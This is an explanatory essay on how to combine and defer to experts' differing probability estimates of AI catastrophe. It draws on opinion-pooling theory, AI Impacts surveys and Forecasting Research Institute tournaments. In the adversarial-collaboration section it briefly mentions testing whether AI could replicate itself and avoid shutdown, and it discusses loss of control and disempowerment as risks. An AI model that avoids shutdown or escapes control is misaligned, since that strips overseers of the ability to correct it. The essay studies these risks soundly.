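# Acting on pooled expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk

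## What a pooled estimate is and what it means to defer to one

A pooled estimate is a single probability computed from the probabilities several experts gave for the same event. Statisticians and philosophers have studied the rules for computing it since at least the 1960s. How to pool estimates is a practical problem in artificial intelligence because experts give widely different probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe, and officials and executives who cannot judge the arguments themselves still have to decide whether to license, fund, delay or release systems.

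Combining expert opinions is a familiar problem in statistics. *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, an early paper, describes a decision maker who knows little about a quantity, consults several experts, and must combine their answers into one she can use. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) add other purposes: a person may want to score a group's past predictions, revise her own opinion, or act on the group's behalf. They warn that no single pooling rule suits all these purposes.

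Suppose an official has five experts' estimates of the probability that AI will cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity before 2100: 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The experts and their estimates are invented. I specify the threshold of harm because "catastrophe" has no fixed meaning and studies define it differently, so an estimate means little without one.

### Probabilities without a track record

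A probability of this kind is a degree of belief, which philosophers also call a credence. An expert who answers 5% is reporting how strongly she expects the event, not how often it has happened in past cases. One can read her answer as a judgment that five cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Researchers get these numbers by elicitation, a structured procedure that fixes the wording of the event and the form of the answer before anyone replies.

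An expert can also state the same belief as odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 5% is odds of 1:19. Odds are convenient because Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, updates them by multiplication. If a test result is four times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not, an expert who accepts that factor and follows the rule multiplies her odds by four. An expert who started at 5% moves from 1:19 to 4:19, which is about 17%.

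In weather forecasting, the usual reason to adopt an expert's numbers is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In an example from Oakes (1985), it rains on 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster of daily rain soon builds up a record that anyone can check.

Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophe. Extinction would leave no one to score the forecasts, and a smaller disaster on the scale of the panel's event is likely to happen once or not at all. Waiting helps only a little. If the catastrophe has not happened by 2100, the 0.1% expert will have given that outcome a probability of 99.9% and the 40% expert 60%, so the evidence will favour the first over the second by a factor of less than 1.7. It will favour the 0.1% expert over the 5% expert by a factor of about 1.05.

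The experts' own confidence doesn't show that they are calibrated either. According to a theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid, which Oakes discusses, a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. All five members of the panel could be certain of this at once. We can test them on questions that resolve within a year or two, but the results bear on the catastrophe question only if their skill carries over to it.

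### Three rules, three answers

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities. With weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that are not negative and add up to one,

$$p_{\text{linear}} = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_np_n.$$

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014), Dietrich and List trace the idea back to Laplace. With equal weights, the example panel's pooled estimate is 11.2%.

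The median is simply the middle answer, 5%.

The logarithmic pool works on odds. One converts each probability to odds, takes the weighted geometric mean, and converts the result back:

$$\frac{p_{\log}}{1-p_{\log}} = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\right)^{w_1} \times \dots \times \left(\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{w_n}.$$

The panel's odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 9 and 2 to 3. Their product is roughly 1 to 25 million, the fifth root of that is roughly 1 to 30, and the pooled estimate is 3.2%. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds comes to the same thing, hence the name.)

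The same five answers therefore yield 11.2%, 5% or 3.2%, depending on the method. The linear pool responds to differences in percentage points, so the 40% answer contributes 8 of the 11.2 points and the 0.1% answer contributes 0.02. The logarithmic pool responds to ratios of odds, so the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 1% to about 9%, and the 0.1% answer affects the result as much as any other. The median depends only on the answers' rank order. The table shows how each estimate changes when one expert's answer becomes more extreme and the other four stay the same.

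| Panel | Linear pool | Median | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 11.2% | 5% | 3.2% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 11.2% | 5% | 1.3% |
| Highest answer rises from 40% to 80% | 19.2% | 5% | 4.5% |

A sceptic who answered zero would make the logarithmic pool zero whatever the others thought, which is why Dietrich and List restrict this method to experts who rule nothing out. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) offers the median as a pool less sensitive to outliers. This helps if the outlying answer is mistaken or insincere, but does harm if it comes from the only person who has understood the problem. The median would also be 5% for a panel of five people who all answered 5%, although that would give an official very different information.

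A single pooled number never shows how far apart the experts' answers were. On the example panel, the highest answer is 400 times the lowest. *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for eliciting and pooling expert judgements, includes a measure of how much the experts' probability distributions overlap. The paper warns that when the overlap is low, pooling may hide a genuine disagreement that should be reported separately. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* cites an older, similar result that weighted averaging is unsatisfactory in simple models when the experts' estimates are far apart. An official who receives only "11.2%" should ask for the five answers behind it.

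### What each rule preserves

Because the rules give different answers, we want a reason to prefer one that does not depend on liking its answer. The usual approach is to list the properties a good rule should have and check which rules have them.

One such property concerns new evidence. Suppose the experts all learn of the test result above and agree that it multiplies the odds by four. The official could have each expert update and then pool the new answers, or she could pool the old answers and update the result herself. A pooling rule that gives the same answer either way is called externally Bayesian, a term that Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) take from Madansky in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*.

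The logarithmic pool passes. Because the weights add up to one, multiplying every expert's odds by four also multiplies their weighted geometric mean by four, so the panel's estimate goes from 3.2% to 11.7% whether the official pools before or after updating. The linear pool fails. If the official pools first and then updates, she gets 33.6%, but if the experts update first, the mean of their new answers is 25.0%. The gap arises because updating the pooled number gives more weight to the experts who had found the test result more likely in advance, above all the 40% expert, whereas averaging the updated answers keeps the weights equal. Dietrich and List point out that such a gap invites manipulation. Whoever holds the test result can move the official's number by more than eight points by choosing when to release it.

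*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest 1984) gives regularity conditions under which the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule. Dietrich and List think these extra conditions are technical and not compelling in themselves. The median is also externally Bayesian for a single yes-or-no question with an odd number of experts, because multiplying every expert's odds by the same factor doesn't change their order.

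A different advantage of the linear pool is that the official can pool each event separately, without asking what the experts think about anything else. This matters when a catastrophe can happen in more than one way. Suppose two experts both put the total probability at 10%. One assigns 9% to deliberate misuse of AI and 1% to loss of control over it, and the other assigns the reverse. The linear pool gives 5% for each cause, which adds up to 10%, the same figure she gets by pooling the experts' totals directly.

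With the logarithmic pool, by contrast, the total can change when the question is divided more finely. For more than two outcomes, this pool takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. That gives about 3.1% for each cause and 6.25% for the total, although both experts said 10%. If the official had asked only the yes-or-no question, the same rule would have given 10%. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* describes this effect with three experts and three outcomes, and its author reports having made a conceptual mistake because they didn't know about it. Whoever decides how finely to divide the question therefore has some power over the logarithmic pool's answer. The linear pool prevents this, but its answer can still be influenced through the timing of evidence.

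The median also pools each event separately, but the resulting probabilities may not sum to 100%. For example, three experts might give misuse 10%, 1% and 1%, and loss of control 1%, 10% and 1%, with the rest of each expert's probability on no catastrophe. The medians are then 1% for misuse, 1% for loss of control and 89% for no catastrophe, which sum to only 91%.

Dietrich and List set out a theorem that, if there are at least three possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that treat each event separately and also return the experts' common opinion when they agree on everything. Linear pools fail the updating test unless one expert has all the weight, so only a rule that follows a single expert can meet all three requirements. Genest proved a similar result, that the only rules meeting two intuitively appealing requirements of group rationality ignore every opinion except one.

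Pooling can also fail to preserve experts' agreement about how events are connected. Suppose one expert gives 10% to a major AI-enabled cyberattack and 10% to a major AI-enabled epidemic, a second gives 50% to each, and both consider the two events independent. The first expert then puts the chance of both at 1%, and the second puts it at 25%. The linear pool gives 30% for each event and 13% for both. Independent events at 30% each would occur together with probability 9%, so the pool implies a connection that neither expert believes in. Dietrich and List note that both linear and logarithmic pools can break independence in this way unless a single expert has all the weight. They add that preserving independence is itself a doubtful requirement when the experts' agreement is accidental and reflects no insight into causes.

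Genest and Zidek surveyed the competing solutions in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), and specialists still have not agreed on one. Dietrich and List hold that linear pooling may be defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way of reaching the best-supported belief. Evans and Guo, in *Combining Evidence* (2022), conclude instead that the linear pool has the most appropriate properties, because it alone preserves a consensus among the experts about what the evidence supports.

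Much of this disagreement goes away once one asks how the experts arrived at their numbers. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) derive the conditions under which each rule returns the correct probability and check them by simulation. Averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and each number is the probability under one of them. Geometric pooling of the odds is correct in other cases, such as when the reports repeat the same evidence. If the experts hold separate, independent evidence and began from a common starting point, neither rule is correct, and the odds should be multiplied instead.

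Both of these descriptions seem reasonable for a panel on AI catastrophe. Its members have probably read much the same papers and differ over how to interpret them, which resembles the case in which Dietrich and List favour the logarithmic pool. But the official might equally say that one of the five has the right picture of how AI will develop and that she cannot tell which. The linear pool is then correct, with her own probabilities for each picture as the weights. The logarithmic pool gives 3.2%, and the linear pool gives 11.2%.

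Some forecasters go further and push an average towards the nearer of 0% and 100%, reasoning that people with different information would be more confident if they could share it. Satopää and his co-authors show that how far to push the average depends on how much information the forecasters already have in common. If a panel's average is well under 50%, this adjustment lowers it, so an official should want to know whether someone has made one.

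### Deference

To defer to a source is to adopt its probability as one's own because the source gave it. The expert principle makes this exact. Writing $P$ for the official's own probabilities and $A$ for the event, she defers to an expert about $A$ if, for every number $p$ the expert might give,

$$P(A \mid \text{the expert's probability for } A \text{ is } p) = p.$$

The left-hand side is the probability she would assign to $A$ after learning only the expert's number. Most people treat a weather forecaster roughly this way. They hear 30% and believe 30% without looking at the pressure chart. Deference in this sense is stronger than taking someone seriously. An official who starts at 1%, hears 40% from an expert and moves to 10% has treated the expert's answer as evidence but has not deferred.

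The principle covers only the official's probability given the expert's number. If she has also seen an unpublished safety test that the expert has not, she needs her probability given both the number and the test, which the principle does not supply. The same problem can arise when she learns something about the expert, such as that he owns shares in an AI company, or that the organisers chose the panel from people who already worked on catastrophic risk.

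A larger difficulty is that the principle does not tell the official what to believe after hearing both the 0.1% expert and the 40% expert, even if she accepts it for each of them alone. If she wants to defer to the panel, she has to apply the principle to the pooled estimate and accept that, given a pooled estimate of $q$, her own probability should be $q$. Trust in the individual members does not establish this further claim.

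In an example from Tammet and colleagues, two perfectly calibrated models examine separate evidence about a yes-or-no question with a starting probability of 50%. When both report 80%, the linear pool (their average) is also 80%, but the true probability given both reports is 94%. Someone who heard only one of the models would do well to defer to it, but deferring to the average of the two would give too low a probability. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* reaches a related, more general conclusion that means and medians waste some of what forecasters collectively know, even when each one reports an accurate assessment of her own information.

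With rain, this would matter little in practice, because one could check the pooled forecast's own record and decide whether to trust it. For catastrophe, the official has to rely on indirect grounds, such as the care taken in the elicitation or the panel's results on nearer-term questions. She also has to accept some responsibility for the number. The five experts gave their answers but didn't choose the rule that combined them into 3.2% or 11.2%, so an official who says she is "just following the experts" is also accepting someone's choice of rule.

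### What to believe, what to do and who decides

Even if the official should defer fully to a pooled estimate, that would settle only what she should believe. What she should do and whether the decision is hers to make are separate questions, and the three are easy to confuse in an argument.

Dietrich and List distinguish two goals of pooling. If the goal is to find the best-supported opinion, more competent experts should count for more. If it is to represent the panel fairly, there is a strong case for equal weights even if some members know less. They also distinguish a consensus, which everybody adopts as her own view, from a compromise, which people use when they act for the group while keeping their private opinions. An official can therefore, without confusion, use 5% in her department's planning while privately believing 1%.

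What the official should do depends on costs as well as probabilities. Every precaution has a break-even probability, the probability of catastrophe above which it is worth its cost. If a precaution breaks even at 8%, the example panel's linear pool is above that threshold and the pools from the other two rules are below it. If it breaks even at 0.05%, even the most sceptical panel member's estimate is above the threshold, so the official can act without pooling. Tammet and colleagues prove that the linear and logarithmic pools of two equally weighted reports always fall on the same side of 50%. Reports of 30% and 80%, for example, give pools of 55% and 57%. With only two experts, then, the choice between these rules doesn't affect a decision that depends on whether something is more likely than not. With three experts, it can. Reports of 0.1%, 80% and 80% give a linear pool of 53% and a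 logarithmic pool of 20%. Precautions against catastrophe usually have much lower break-even probabilities, and at those thresholds the two rules can lead to different decisions even with two experts.

The right to decide comes separately, from a statute, a company's articles, or the consent of the people who bear the risk. Perfect calibration would not give an expert the authority to license a reactor or release a model, and an official who has that authority remains responsible for the decision when she defers. Elkin and Pettigrew argue that groups are answerable for the opinions they act on, and that choosing a pooling rule brings some of that responsibility with it. They imagine a company board that is liable for an injury if its collective probability of causing one exceeded some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 30% and the board has the example panel's opinions and the test result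 from earlier. Under the linear pool, the board's probability is 33.6% if it pools before updating, which makes it liable, but 25.0% if it pools afterwards, which does not. In the public argument of 2026 over a 10% risk of extinction from AI, two people could accept the figure and still disagree about whether a company has the authority to run that risk on everyone else's behalf.

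## Surveys of AI researchers: one question, several summary numbers

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has asked thousands of AI researchers a question much like the one the example panel answered. It has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. It conducted the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, reports that respondents put the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. The median was 5% in 2023.

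| Round | Respondents analysed | Median probability of extinction or similar | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

High-level machine intelligence here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 5% for 2016, which comes from a different question, about the long-run effects of such machines. Respondents divided their probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. The medians, in that order, were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to only 80%.

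### Three wordings

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of the main question, and its *FAQ* on methods gives the text of each. In the general version, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version adds "within the next 100 years". The third specifies human inability to control future advanced AI systems as the cause.

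The general version covers the events in the other two, so neither of those events can be more probable than the general one. The 2023 results for the hundred-year version were consistent with this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives its mean as 14.4%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the general version's mean as 16.2%. Both versions had a median of 5%. But the loss-of-control version had a median of 10%, twice that of the general version. Although no individual contradicted herself, random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so the wording probably accounts for much of the difference. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

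The jump from 5% to 10% also looks larger than it is. Every median AI Impacts has reported for these questions through 2023 is exactly 5% or 10%, which suggests people answer in round numbers. If hardly anyone answers between 5% and 10%, the median stays at 5% until half the respondents say 10% or more, and then it doubles. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents in 2023 gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. In 2024 the share across all three versions was 51%. A fairly small shift in opinion could therefore have doubled the general version's median between the two rounds, and its mean rose by only about two points.

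AI Impacts considers the result robust because the median was at least 5% on every version of the question and in every round. That supports a claim of "at least 5%", but it doesn't help an official decide on a precaution that is worth taking only if the risk is above 8%.

Wording matters far more when the same researchers estimate dates. In 2023 they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, but put their median date for the full automation of labour 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this gap as a framing effect. An occupation consists of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. In 2024 the gap was still 56 years, and Portfolio reports that the authors do not know why it is so large.

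### Why the mean is nearly twice the median

Across the three versions, 1,489 people answered in 2024, and their mean answer was 18.2%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less, half 10% or less, and three quarters 25% or less.

The mean exceeds the median because an answer can be at most 10 points below the median but up to 90 points above it. The quartiles (1%, 10% and 25%) imply that the most worried quarter of respondents accounts for at least half of the mean. If everyone else had answered as high as the quartiles allow, they would have contributed 9 of the mean's 18.2 points, so the top quarter's average answer must have been at least 37%. If everyone else had answered as low as possible, that average would have been about 62%.

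The mean is the linear pool with equal weights. Just under half of the respondents gave less than 10%, and 26% gave 25% or more, so an official who received only "18%" could wrongly assume that a typical researcher believes something close to that. She would learn more from those two shares than from either average, because they show how many researchers hold which view. Hanania thinks a non-expert can generally trust an expert consensus, but that there isn't one here.

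### Answers of zero

The logarithmic pool does not work on the unadjusted answers, because a single answer of 0% makes the pooled estimate zero. An answer of 100% gives infinite odds, and if the data contain both, the pool is undefined. AI Impacts mentions entries of 0%, and Hanania describes answers as high as 100%.

An analyst has to alter the data before using this rule, and the result depends heavily on how they alter it. Suppose the most sceptical member of the example panel answers 0% instead of 0.1%.

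| What the analyst does with the 0% answer | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|
| Keeps it | 0% |
| Replaces it with 0.0001% | 0.8% |
| Replaces it with 0.01% | 2.0% |
| Replaces it with 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Drops the expert | 7.3% |

Dropping the expert may look like the cleanest solution, but it removes the panel's strongest sceptic because of her opinion.

A single zero has a fifth of the weight in this panel but would have very little in a large survey, once the analyst had replaced it. However, the survey may contain many zeros, since a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less. Grace suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent. She correctly points out that this would not affect the median and would barely affect the mean. It could, though, change the result of the logarithmic pool severalfold.

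Some answers above zero may also be too high, because people who rarely work with small probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI before 2100. In a follow-up, participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

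The participants were members of the public, and the follow-up changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it is unclear which change mattered. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to guess close to a number one has just seen, and notes that at least one of the two medians must be wrong by orders of magnitude. Grace replies that a person who believes 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good answer if respondents are rounding, but it is weaker against anchoring, because an anchored respondent has no 0.0001% in mind to round. Her other evidence is more useful against anchoring. Researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who haven't. If anchoring had inflated the estimates, one would expect these researchers to have come across other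 rare risks and revised downwards.

### Who answered

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. About 760 researchers, equal to 4% of the addresses, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome, and the views of the other invited researchers can only be inferred.

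When Grace presented the 2023 results from *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on an online forum, one reader objected that many researchers aren't concerned about AI risk and may never have opened the survey. The response rate in that round was 15%. Another commenter estimated that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond, a reported share of 40% would correspond to a true share of about 20%. The commenter thought a threefold effect was implausibly large for a survey whose invitation mentioned only progress in AI. On the 2024 figures, the same factor would reduce the 51% to about 26%, and a factor of two would reduce it to 34%.

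AI Impacts tested for this kind of bias in the 2023 round. About 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have left in protest at the extinction questions. Even if the least concerned 5% had dropped out and the next 5% had skipped the question, the median would still have been 5%. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher probabilities, so their low response rate biases the results downward.

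The most informative test compares respondents by their interest in the subject. Those who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample, so people with a strong prior concern did not produce the 5%. This check is less decisive for the 2024 round, which had a lower response rate and a higher median. The matching medians also weaken the case for officials to defer to the 5% as a summary of expert analysis, because some of the respondents who had given the topic little thought could not remember ever having thought about it.

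According to the 2024 study, its sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. These researchers know more about unreleased systems than others do and have more money at stake, but nobody knows which way their answers would move the pooled estimate. The makeup of a group can affect its average a great deal. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the general question, the mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, along with changes in the question and the passage of more than two years.

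Even a perfectly representative survey of AI researchers would sample people whose expertise is in building AI. The probability of extinction also depends on how governments, companies and armies use the technology and respond to early accidents, and publishing at a machine learning conference is no evidence of skill in predicting these things. Experts' forecasts of technical progress have also been wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median member of a different expert panel expected the best AI system of 2026 to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems. Based on results soon afterwards, the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This error does not show whether the same people's estimates of catastrophe are too low, but it is a reason not to assume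 they are accurate.

Grace writes that the experts disagree so widely on many questions that each must be fairly inaccurate on average, though this doesn't show how good their combined judgment is. She recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates and responding with more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers.

### What an official may infer

The survey suggests that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about it, and Grace thinks that refuting this claim is one of the survey's main uses. Many optimists are concerned too. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

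Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary worry when asked an open question. This is compatible with widespread concern about existential risk, since a person can put a 10% probability on extinction or disempowerment and still worry mostly about disinformation.

An official concerned with the deaths of a tenth of humanity before 2100 would need much more justification to adopt 10% as her own probability. The 10% covers extinction or permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts doesn't know how much of it respondents assigned to extinction. Disempowerment might kill nobody, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might leave humans in control, and the general wording of the question has no deadline. A pooled number also leaves out anyone who thinks the question has no good answer. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade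 kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, in which one group said that too little is known to make an estimate, while three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%.

She should be equally careful with the low answers. A reader's comment under Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict the technology. If so, she can't use their forecasts as an argument against restricting it. The respondents also disagree about what to do. A 2024 question asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

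How useful the survey is for a decision depends on the precaution. If a precaution breaks even at a 0.1% risk, it doesn't matter whether the estimate is 5%, 10% or 18%. Three quarters of the respondents gave at least 1%, but the decision-maker has to judge whether an answer of that size reflects a considered belief or the habit of thinking in whole percentages. If a precaution breaks even at 8%, she would reject it using the 2023 median and adopt it using the 2024 median, although the average answer rose by only about two points.

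## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: two expert groups that did not converge

The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys answered alone, with nobody to challenge their numbers. If experts disagree mainly because they haven't heard each other's best arguments, a long, well-organised discussion should bring their estimates closer and leave an official with less disagreement to resolve by pooling. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people debated nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other threats from June to October. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and the others were domain experts who work on one or more of the risks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters'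 skill would produce good consensus estimates, but the two groups stayed far apart on AI.

### How the tournament worked

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. In the fourth, participants could read another mixed team's arguments before settling on their final forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

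Nobody can pay forecasters today for being right about 2100, so the institute needed other incentives. It gave prizes for written arguments that made other participants' forecasts more accurate. For questions about dates after 2030, it also used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict what the other experts and superforecasters will forecast and score higher the closer they get. The rationale is that someone who understands a question well can also predict what other thoughtful people will conclude, although a participant who simply knows what the group tends to believe can score well too.

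Hadshar, who summarised the AI results together with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction includes the population falling below 5,000. All these forecasts predate November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

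The superforecaster medians come from 88 people and the expert medians from about 30, so a pooled estimate depends on whether it weights the groups or the people equally. A linear pool that gives each group half the weight puts the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 7.1%. Weighting each person equally, using the group's median as each member's answer, gives 4.6%.

The experts were also an unusual selection. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* give a dropout rate of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. They also quote the full report's finding that about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the most serious threats to humanity. These figures cover experts on all the risks, not just those on AI. Still, the 12% seems to come from people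 willing to spend months on a forecasting contest, many of whom belonged to a community that already worried about AI.

Reciprocal scores are weak grounds for deciding which group to believe. Participants with the best scores gave lower estimates. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 3% for catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts with one another. An official who weighted participants by these scores would lower her estimate, possibly only because the superforecasters knew each other.

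The groups disagreed much less about what to do. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 nearly twice as likely as an AI one. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when the institute asked them, after the tournament, to allocate $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks. Hadshar suggests this was because they considered AI underfunded at the margin. An official with a small research budget could therefore have followed both groups without pooling their estimates.

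### Why so few people changed their minds

The institute paid people to persuade each other, but few minds changed, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had carefully updated on evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will embarrass them for decades. They also report that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. I don't think the difference between their long-range and short-range forecasts tells us much, because someone who sincerely believes the danger will come late would forecast the same way.

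Some participants gave more mundane reasons in the comments on the institute's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten most of the details. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out exactly where and why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned experts. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic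 spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilisation) was 0.1%, and the concerned group's was 25%. By the end the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

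### What explained the gap

The participants looked for cruxes, short-term questions whose answers would most change their long-range estimates. These would usually resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like replicate itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without one.

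Even so, the institute calculated that one of its top cruxes would on average close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 points for the median pair of participants. It adds that probably no question could close most of a large gap, since people who knew of one would already disagree less.

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90%, and the concerned group at 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

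Much of the gap at 2100 is therefore about timing. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would have severe negative effects, such as a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. Hadshar reports a similar pattern from a survey after the 2022 tournament. Among those who answered it, the AI experts' median for extinction by AI before 2100 had been 2%, about nine times the superforecasters' 0.225%. When both groups assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070 and looked ahead to 2200, the experts' median for human extinction was 7% and the superforecasters' was 3%.

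The two groups differed partly because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. A reader of the institute's summary thought this greater trust might be a side effect of the debate, because anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to offer a theory of why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is a very strong sign that this one is too. This reasoning depends on a good record on short-range questions carrying over to the question of AI risk.

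### Pooling the two groups

If an official pools the two groups' medians with equal weights, she gets these figures:

| | Sceptics | Concerned | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 25% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| End | 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |

Eight weeks of discussion lowered the linear pool by 2.5 points and the logarithmic pool by 0.1. Switching from the linear to the logarithmic pool lowers the starting figure by more than 10. (A 2026 proposal would avoid averaging and treat the groups' figures as a lower and an upper value, called Belief and Plausibility.)

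Philosophers study how to respond to this situation under the name of peer disagreement. A peer is, roughly, someone you would have considered as likely as yourself to be right before you learned that you disagreed. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Elga defends the equal-weight view, that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. David Christensen, who is sympathetic to this approach, gives the example of two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, neither should assume that the other made the mistake.

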